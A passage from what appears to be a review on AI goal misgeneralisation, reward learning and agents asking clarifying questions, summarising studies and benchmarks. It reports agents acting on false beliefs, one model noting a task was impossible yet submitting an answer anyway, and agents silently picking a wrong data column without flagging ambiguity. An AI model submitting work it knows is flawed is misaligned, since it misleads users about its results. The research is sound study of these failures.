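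The discriminating levels don't have to match deployment exactly. In an additional experiment, the cheese appeared only within a limited area around the corner during training, but could appear anywhere during testing. Domain randomization performed poorly regardless of the area's size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

These results fall short of the theorem's guarantee. As discriminating levels became rarer, the adversaries used fewer of them, and each regret-based method failed once their share fell low enough. To look for gaps, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. The mouse missed the cheese in fewer positions with better methods and larger shares of discriminating levels, but some blind spots remained.

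Keys and Chests exposed a more basic weakness in the practical estimator. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and uses up one key per chest, so it can open at most three chests in either kind of level. It often comes across a chest by accident when there are ten, but when there are only three and it is busy collecting keys, it rarely does well even by luck. The estimator then has no good result to compare with the agent's usual performance.

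Suppose the agent could open three chests in such a level but usually opens one and has never opened more. Its true regret is about 2, but the practical estimator gives 0, so the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. It also did worse than replay, apparently because bad estimates can mislead a method more when it can create its own levels. With the exact estimator, ACCEL solved the same task.

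This failure could matter beyond this maze, because an estimate based on the agent's own best result can reveal a proxy goal only if the agent sometimes achieves the intended goal by accident. An agent that pursues the proxy more consistently produces less evidence that a better result was possible.

### Which goal the agent learns

Under the first theorem, an agent can learn a proxy, but some agents may learn the intended goal even without discriminating levels. If training usually produced the intended goal, designed scenarios would matter less. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what agents learn when several goals fit their training.

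Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The mazes contained no other object, so "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to red crosses" all earned the same reward. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

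The agents' choices were orderly, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which of two objects it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

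The first round of training also left lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent that learned to reach red diamonds and was then trained on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

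Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. The agent gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training raises the total for the target object until it reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and the agent learns all features equally easily. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" 0.5 each. A red cross then starts at 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5, split equally between "red" and "cross". "Red" ends at 0.75 and "cross" at 0.25, while "diamond" stays at 0.5. An agent trained only on red crosses would have given "cross" 0.5.

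More training therefore doesn't correct a proxy that still works. It can strengthen the proxy and leave less for the agent to learn about the intended goal. This changes in a level that separates the two. Suppose a red ring is next to the red cross, only the cross is rewarded, and the agent goes to each half the time. Under the model's equations, the next update strengthens "cross", weakens "ring" and leaves "red" unchanged, because both objects are red.

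Brown and Young's full model lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. When they fitted it only to agents trained without a second object in the maze, it predicted the preferences of agents trained with a second object almost as well as a model fitted to all the agents. If this works in larger systems, designers could predict which proxy a course of training favours and design scenarios that separate it from the intended goal.

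That condition is far from certain. All the agents were small image-processing networks in toy mazes, each trained only once, and such networks already tend to favour shape over colour. The order of training mattered less overall than the most striking cases suggest, since a version of the model that left it out was nearly as accurate. Brown and Young also didn't test regret-based training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a feature's prominence affects how many discriminating levels an agent needs. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input recorded the cheese's position once and the dish's six times. When the input recorded the dish's position only once, even domain randomization worked fairly well with a small share of discriminating levels. Repeating the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Their adversaries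 picked out discriminating levels at about the same rate however often it was repeated, since regret depends on how much reward the agent misses, not why.

### What designers have to supply

All of this depends on the assumptions that designers can train on discriminating levels and that the reward in those levels is correct.

The level generator or editing tool has to be able to produce discriminating levels, though designers don't have to recognize those levels themselves. In runs where the generator produced none, replay had none to select and the main version of ACCEL couldn't create any, so both failed. Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese, still succeeded.

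This partly answers Plaut's objection that nobody can think of every situation in advance. If a simulator can put any household object on his coffee robot's work surface, its designers need to have thought of varying the objects, but not of vases in particular. The simulated vases still have to break like real ones. The second theorem covers only situations that the adversary could have chosen, which excludes anything the simulator can't represent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other approaches may be necessary when no discriminating level is available before deployment, and they point to the work of Trinh and colleagues on agents that ask for help.

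The second assumption is harder to meet. Suppose the coffee robot's reward counts cups of coffee and ignores breakages. A robot that knocks over a vase and delivers the coffee has no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting that kitchen. Now suppose a vase blocks the only way to the coffee machine. A careful robot stops and earns nothing, but it could have earned the full reward by breaking the vase, so its regret is as high as possible. The adversary would select this kitchen repeatedly, which would train the robot to break the vase.

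Domain randomization would do less damage here, because the robot would rarely meet a blocked machine. Regret-based training amplifies whatever the reward favours in rare situations, even when the reward is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary can find or construct rarer levels. Such an adversary would also be better at finding the rare levels in which the reward is wrong.

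A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but not whether a household cares more about its coffee or its vase. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that separate it from its proxies, and still encourage safe behaviour there. Designers could also show people one of these levels during training and ask what the robot should do.

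## The case for putting the questions to people during training

The coffee robot's reward favours breaking a vase in its path only because its designers never considered that something might block the way to the machine. Before the robot goes on sale, a person can look at such a kitchen and show what the robot should do, and her response can become part of the training. This approach falls between asking users at deployment and relying on the designers' foresight. The system or its designers look for scenarios that would distinguish between the candidate goals, show them to a person, and train on the response.

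An answer given during training can change what the system learns, and so what it does for every later user. Answering takes people's time, so much of the research is about choosing the few scenarios most worth showing them.

### Why one environment leaves several goals possible

The usual starting point is inverse reinforcement learning. The learner gets an environment and a record of what a person did there, and it looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour a good choice, but there are nearly always many such functions.

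In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate a harmless form of this problem from a serious one. In the harmless form, which they call *representational unidentifiability*, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so no experiment can tell them apart and there is no need to. For example, valuing four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 is equivalent to valuing them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point differ.

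In the serious form, *experimental unidentifiability*, two rewards fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In an example from the same paper, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it values each.

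CoinRun's training levels have the same defect, because someone who runs to the right-hand end of every level may want to reach either the coin or the wall.

### How far one demonstration shifts the odds

Suppose a learner is watching a person play and considers two possible goals, "coin" and "wall". Reaching the right one is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. People make mistakes, so the learner assumes that the person is *noisily rational*, meaning that she picks better actions more often but not always. In the standard version of this model, the probability that she picks action a when her goal is R is

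P(a | R) = exp(c × Q(a, R)) / Σ exp(c × Q(b, R)),

where Q(a, R) is the most she can still achieve after action a, and the sum runs over every action b open to her. The number c measures her reliability. At c = 0 she chooses at random, and as c grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Let c be 3.

In the first level the coin is at the wall, and she can either run to the right or stay. Under both goals, running is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so she runs with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95.3%, whichever goal she has. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "coin" against "wall" by the ratio of the probabilities that she runs under each goal. That ratio is 1, so no number of demonstrations like this one would change the odds.

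In the second level the coin is off to the left, and she has time to reach only the coin or the wall. She goes to the coin. She would do this with probability 95.3% if she wants the coin and 4.7% if she wants the wall, so her choice shifts the odds towards "coin" by a factor of e³, or about 20. A learner that began with even odds now gives "coin" a probability of 95.3%. A learner that began at 99 to 1 in favour of "wall" would still reach 80% for "coin" after two such demonstrations and almost 99% after three.

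The factor is this large because she has to choose between the coin and the wall in this level. If she could collect the coin and still reach the wall slightly late, so that the wall was worth 0.9 instead of 1, she would make the detour with probability 95.3% under "coin" and 42.6% under "wall". The odds would then shift by a factor of only 2.2.

The person's reliability matters just as much. If c is really 1, a demonstration in the second level should shift the odds by a factor of 2.7, and a learner that assumes c = 3 will draw a much stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

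When no further demonstration is available, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the feedback and treat it as the right one, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They propose choosing the behaviour whose worst loss across all those rewards is smallest, and they use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback was. With the coin at the wall, running right satisfies both goals and the loss is zero. In the level that forces a choice, an agent that knows nothing more can do no better than pick at random, for an expected loss of 0.5. Designers can tell from that figure that they need another demonstration before they release anything.

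### Choosing which environment to show

Amin and Singh first ask how fast a learner could identify a reward if it could rebuild the environment at will. The learner would start by grouping all the places into pairs and letting the agent choose which place in each pair to stay in. Each such experiment halves the number of candidates for the best place, and the same procedure finds the worst. Then, in every other place, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. The learner adjusts the odds of each gamble until it has narrowed the place's value to a small range.

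Because all the places run in parallel, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of places and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 places and an error of 1%, about 27 environments would be enough, with ten to find the best place, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

It is unrealistic to assume that the learner can send the agent anywhere and see what it would do in every place, and that the agent never makes a mistake. So Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. From a sample of mazes, the learner picked the one that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the agent gave the least helpful response possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square was 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes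 at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the selective learner had matched after 16 mazes. With only one maze, the error never fell below 5.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to noisily rational demonstrators and larger tasks. Their learner works in rounds. It picks an environment, watches an expert act there, updates its belief about the reward and picks again. It chooses the environment T that achieves

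max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)],

where π is a policy, V its return, V* the best possible return, and E an average over the learner's current belief about the reward R. In words, the learner finds the policy that does best on its current belief, and then looks for the environment where even that policy is likely to fall furthest short.

If the learner thinks the goal is equally likely to be the coin or the wall, a level with the coin at the wall scores 0, because running right is correct either way. A level that forces a choice between them scores 0.5, so the learner shows that one. After one demonstration in favour of the coin, that level's score drops to 0.05, and a different level may be more useful. Levels that nobody can solve score 0, as does uncertainty about places that no sensible policy would visit. A learner trying to pin down every detail of the reward would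 waste demonstrations on those places.

The regret-based training in the earlier mazes took the reward as given and could use thousands of levels because only the agent had to play them. Here the reward is uncertain, and an expert has to play each level.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested their method in a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to go to the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some revealed nothing because they were impossible to solve.

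The second test used four simulated control tasks and a version of the method that works from rough estimates of the reward instead of a full probability distribution. Every learner saw 50 demonstrations, either all in one environment or spread over five (ten in the maze task). Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on each learned reward in ten unfamiliar environments. The table gives the scores with standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

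| Task | Environments chosen by the learner | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in every task. The benefit of choosing the environments carefully is less certain, because random choice did slightly better in two tasks and the margins of error are wide in the other two. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so inferring a reward isn't always the best use of demonstrations.

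More demonstrations in the same environment helped much less than demonstrations in new ones. In the continuous maze, the learner confined to one environment didn't improve significantly with more demonstrations, while the learner that chose new environments improved steadily until it levelled off at about 65% of expert performance after 25 demonstrations.

These scores measure how well a learned reward transfers to new environments when a new policy is trained in each one. A deployed agent usually has to use the policy it already has, and the CoinRun agents learned the wrong policy from a correct reward. The scenarios that reveal a person's goal can therefore also serve as training levels for the agent meant to pursue it.

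### Asking designers about the reward they wrote

Designers often write down a reward instead of demonstrating the task. A written reward can be wrong in ways that never show up in training, a problem called goal misspecification. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

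They apply the noisily rational model to the designer's choice of reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is in the training environment, judged by the true reward, and β is how reliable the designer is. If the coffee robot's training kitchens contained no vases, a true reward that punishes breakages and one that ignores them explain the designer's choice equally well. The silence about vases in the written reward is then no evidence that she doesn't care about them.

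In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and the robot later meets lava. The robot considers many rewards that fit the original one and picks the route that scores best when each step is judged by whichever of those rewards rates it lowest. In simulation, this cautious robot drove onto lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to work out the designer's wishes from terrain that the classifier had already sorted into familiar types.

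A robot that avoids unfamiliar things in case they are harmful will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, so she doesn't have to find one that works everywhere. The system then infers the true reward from all of them together.

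*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the system choose the questions. In its example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she never mentioned overnight flights. On the next trip, the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight.

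The person's final reward reveals only which flight she considered best. The system can learn more by having her compare options she would normally reject. It asks her to choose between a reward that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the system learns that she will pay $2 more to avoid travelling overnight. Comparisons like this can in principle recover her complete ranking of the rewards. Five candidate rewards can be ranked in 120 ways, while asking which is best has only five possible answers.

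To choose a question, the system estimates how uncertain it is about Alice's answer and subtracts how uncertain it would still be if it knew what she wanted. The subtraction gives low scores to questions she would answer more or less at random. In the coin example with even odds, a demonstration in the level that forces a choice provides about 0.72 bits of information by this measure, and one in the level with the coin at the wall provides none.

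Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and a navigation task. After asking as few as five questions about small sets of candidate rewards, the system made better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, even when the sets were chosen at random. Choosing the sets for their information value improved the results further. But a program gave all the answers, and it was exactly as reliable as the system assumed. Real designers could be wrong more often, or in a consistent direction.

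Questions of this kind can only reveal preferences about what the training environment contains. If none of the training flights had been overnight, comparing them could not have revealed what Alice thinks of overnight travel. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to deal with this.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) combines the two ideas. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the human writes a reward, the system looks for an unusual environment in which that reward fails, and the human revises it. For the coffee robot, the system would find the kitchen with the blocked machine and show it to the designer before the robot trains there.

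### Naming what the demonstrator neglected

Even when the training environment is varied enough, the person sometimes leaves something out. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) describes a robot that notices the inconsistency and asks about it.

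Their model gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own measure of attention:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ)),

where ξ is a path of the arm, φᵢ(ξ) is the value of feature i along it, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect this. When βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ makes the demonstrations equally likely, and they contain no information about whether she cares.

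To find these features, the robot measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. A feature varies less when the person attends to it. Some features vary more than others regardless of attention, so Merker and colleagues first simulate the task to measure how much each varies when an agent pursues it and when an agent ignores it. The robot compares the real demonstrations with both patterns and infers which set of features the person most probably neglected. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and the person demonstrates again with this in mind.

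The robot learns from both sets of demonstrations but weights them differently, relying on the first for the features the person seemed to attend to and on the second for the features it asked about.

A simulated robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The four reward features were the cup's distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and its angle. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The method learned a better reward than asking about random features did in all four tests with one neglected feature and all six with two, though the size of the gain varied. It did almost as well as a version that was given the neglected features in advance. When the teacher neglected height, the initial reward was already good, because paths that did well on the other features also tended to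 stay low.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people each guide a real arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either simply requested demonstrations, first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Under each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about the distance to people and three for one that had learned too little about the laptop. Merker and colleagues combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst paths in the test set.

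| | Request only | Robot performs first | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants who preferred to see the robot perform said correcting a path was easier than responding to a description, but people in that condition often misjudged which feature was the problem.

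The improvement depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the score in the third condition fell by 0.017, much as in the other two. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit of naming a feature may therefore come from knowing what the person was attending to when she responded. This is still a reason to ask, because without the question the choice of weights would be a guess. The demonstrations themselves also became less consistent on the features that the robot hadn't named.

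The study tested the robot's explanation but not its ability to detect which feature the earlier demonstrations neglected. The researchers had chosen that feature in advance, and the robot always named the right one. They had also told participants to care about all four features. In ordinary use, the robot might ask about a feature that doesn't matter to the user, and Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether the feature matters.

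The robot can only ask about features already on its list. In simulation, a language model removed irrelevant items, such as the distance to a fork, but no step adds missing features. If the designers forgot to include vases, the robot won't detect that people steer around them inconsistently.

High variation is also the wrong signal for CoinRun. Every demonstration there ends at both the coin and the wall, so neither feature varies and the person appears to care about both. This method finds features that people handled inconsistently, but it can't separate features that always occur together, so someone still has to move the coin away from the wall.

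### Turning questions from deployment into training scenarios

Deployment could supply the scenarios that designers fail to imagine. Suppose a coffee robot stops in front of a vase and asks its owner what to do. Her reply settles what the robot does that morning, but the developers could also save the scene, rebuild it in a simulator and ask other people about it before training the next version. The answers would then guide robots in other kitchens too. Collecting scenes this way would weaken Plaut's objection that nobody can think of every situation in advance, since the situations would come from use.

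Asking about one saved scene is rarely enough to show what the owner wants. If she says "go around it", she may want the robot to protect fragile things, expensive things, or anything that belongs to her. All three rules fit her answer, so training on it would create a new ambiguity. The developers would have to ask about versions of the scene in which the rules call for different actions, such as one with a cheap glass and another with a neighbour's umbrella. The methods for selecting environments could help them choose these versions.

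They would also need to save more than the moment when the agent asks its question. A snapshot of the CoinRun agent asking for help at the far wall would have left out the misplaced coin, which a record of the whole level would have included.

It would also matter whose answers go into training. The owner can decide about her own vase, but she has no authority over how the robot treats other people's. Developers could use her question to find the scenario, then ask a wider group for the answer.

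The resulting collection would still have a large gap, because it would contain only situations in which a system asked a question. If a robot broke the vase without asking, the collection would not include that case, and the developers would have to learn about it from a complaint.

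## Whether models notice what they should ask about

Asking for clarification only helps when a system detects a gap in its instructions, and current models miss many of these gaps. A robot may break a vase even though its owner is in the next room, ready to tell it what to do, because it didn't detect that there was anything to ask about.

The dispute is over how long models will keep missing gaps they should ask about. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a skill that developers have so far neglected to train. If this is right, the weakness is temporary, and today's results reveal little about whether asking could eventually replace designed scenarios. The opposing view is that models learn what counts as a gap from examples, so they will keep missing the kinds that their examples didn't include.

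### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, contains 300 tasks. An agent repairs real software in half of them and answers a question by querying a database in the other half. Specialists planted 1,131 gaps in complete tasks, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, as when a question about "quick pit stops" gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from one user to the next. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

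The specialists rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, and they made sure the answer wasn't in the agent's files. They kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without help and that at least one model usually passed with complete information. A failure is therefore more likely to come from not asking the right questions than from a lack of programming skill.

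The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another language model that has a list of the planted gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The tool treats very broad questions as irrelevant, and if a question touches several gaps, it gives the answer to only one.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

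precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asks 40 questions and resolves all four gaps with four of them scores 18%, because its precision is 10%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest scores 40%, although it will almost certainly fail the task. The measure penalizes asking too little and asking too much, but it weights every gap equally, whereas in practice the value of a question depends on how serious a mistake would be.

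The table shows results for six of the ten models on the benchmark's full leaderboard. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database tasks passed | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Coding tasks passed | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5% | 14% | 55% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
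| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 52% | 69% | 32% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 59% | 36% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 61% | 54% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 63% | 43% | 15% | 35% | 27% |

When given all the information from the start, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 91% of the database tasks and between 67% and 85% of the coding tasks. The drop is so steep partly because an agent must close every gap to pass a task. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it has a 13% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. With a 90% chance per gap, those figures would be 66% and 96%. A moderate improvement in detection could therefore raise pass rates a great deal.

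Such an improvement has already happened once. GPT-5.5 found about twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4 in both kinds of task, and its pass rate in coding rose from 1% to 32%. This is the best evidence in the table that the weakness is temporary. But GPT-5.5 still missed nearly half of the gaps, and Claude Opus 4.7 found hardly more than Claude Opus 4.6, so a newer model doesn't always notice more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest models on the leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether their successors have improved further.

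Most of the gaps can't be seen from the request alone. For instance, a request for players with a high overall rating seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the ask_human tool but no access to the databases or their documentation, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the easiest to find without that access, since both conflicting parts often appear in the request.

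An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of the information it needs. It has to keep watching for gaps while it works and decide for each one whether it can find the answer itself.

Some agents fail even after finding signs of trouble. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without any sign of doubt. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on an economic resilience column that, according to the documentation, did not exist in the working database. Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to write in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submit an answer anyway. Even with ask_human available, it submitted work despite clear evidence of a mistake in 40% of the database failures where it had pursued the wrong objective or invented information, though there were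 only 20 such failures. It may be easier to train an agent to act on doubts it already has than to train one that never doubts.

### When a request looks complete

In HiL-Bench, people decided what counted as a gap. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, also at Scale AI, let the agents' failures decide. In their procedure, a language model splits a complete task into pieces of information and estimates how badly the task would go without each piece (its criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (its guessability). The program then ranks the pieces by

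priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

If the output file must have a particular name, that name has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. The name of an input file may matter just as much, but an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5.

Pu and colleagues remove one or two pieces of information from a task and run agents on what is left. If every attempt fails, they class the missing information as critical to the outcome. If the attempts end differently and some succeed, they class the variant as "divergent", and if all succeed, they class the gap as harmless. They also discard variants in which the removal has produced a different, complete task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", and an agent that finds all users has done nothing wrong.

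This left 285 variants of tasks from three existing benchmarks. Pu and colleagues tested the models on these variants with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives average pass rates across the models.

| Benchmark | Original tasks | Information missing | Information missing, asking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
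| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, where each variant comes from a different original task, asking recovered 29 of the 52 lost percentage points. The other two rows are harder to interpret this way because some original tasks produced several variants.

Models differed widely around these averages. In SWE-Bench Pro, 31 of the variants lacked information critical to the outcome. GPT-5.2 passed none of these without asking and 71% with asking, about the same as its 72% on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 45% to 48%. The simulated user could answer both models, but across all the SWE-Bench Pro variants, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%.

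GPT-5.2 achieved this partly by asking about almost everything. On MCP-Atlas it asked in 97% of attempts, even though a fifth of the variants had harmless gaps. On those variants, its pass rate was 85% with the asking tool and 95% without it, a difference of two tasks.

Models sometimes notice that they should ask and still don't. When Pu and colleagues added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. When the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask raised its average progress through the tasks by 26 points with the waiting user and by 17 with the executive. Reluctance to interrupt may also explain some of the silence in other experiments.

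How information is removed also affects whether a model notices the gap. In one office task, the agent has to centre the text in a spreadsheet horizontally and make the headers sky blue, using an exact colour code given in the request. Deleting the details leaves an instruction to make sure that "all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to suggest that something is missing. In a vaguer version, the headers should be "a specific shade of blue". This reads like a normal instruction, so an agent can pick a blue and continue without asking.

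Pu and colleagues compared these ways of removing details in a separate trial of one agent, Gemini 3 Flash, on 233 candidate variants of office tasks. It passed 29.6% when the details were deleted, 27.5% when they were replaced with generic phrases such as "an appropriate color", and only 19.2% when they were replaced with vague ones. They suggest that agents make confident assumptions about vague references, while deletions may help them notice that something is missing. This is plausible, but the researchers counted failures, not questions, so the vague versions may have been harder for some other reason. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) report in *ClarEval* that coding agents also have particular trouble with ambiguous terms, although some of the differences they describe between models don't match the paper's own scores.

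All 285 variants in the main benchmark use deletion. If vague wording is harder to notice, those results are too favourable to the models, because people who write in a hurry are more likely to be vague than to leave out part of a sentence.

A request can also look complete because the data seem to supply what it leaves out. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data-analysis tasks. In one, an agent has to predict how many bicycles people will rent, which the records list in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same overall distribution of values, and changed the request to "predict value". The agent can build a working model for either column, and nothing in the result shows that it may have predicted the wrong one.

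Five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of 51 such tasks, and none ever mentioned the ambiguity. Choosing at random between the two plausible columns would be wrong half the time. The agents could not ask questions in this condition, but they could have pointed out the ambiguity when they handed in their work.

In another condition, each agent could ask one question before it began modelling, and a language model answered truthfully. This recovered much of the lost performance. But instructions that encouraged questions led agents to ask about fully specified tasks, and more cautious instructions led them to make choices in ambiguous tasks without asking. No combination of model and instructions avoided both faults, so better prompting alone doesn't seem to be enough.

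### Whether the question comes in time

An agent that has spent an hour building the wrong table may have to start again when it learns what the user wanted. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the value of an answer at different stages of a task. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants and counted how many actions each model needed with full information. Then they disabled asking and supplied the missing information in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The results therefore don't depend on whether the agent would have noticed that information was missing.

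The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means information about which data or files to use.

| Missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
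| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

According to the study's abstract, information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, but these figures show a smaller loss. On MCP-Atlas, an answer at 10% adds 38 percentage points compared with no answer. An answer at 30% still adds 10 points, about a quarter of that benefit, and one at 50% adds 4. By 70% the benefit is gone. These results come from only 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded with an answer at 10%, nine at 30%, eight at 50% and seven after that, so each drop after 30% reflects a single case.

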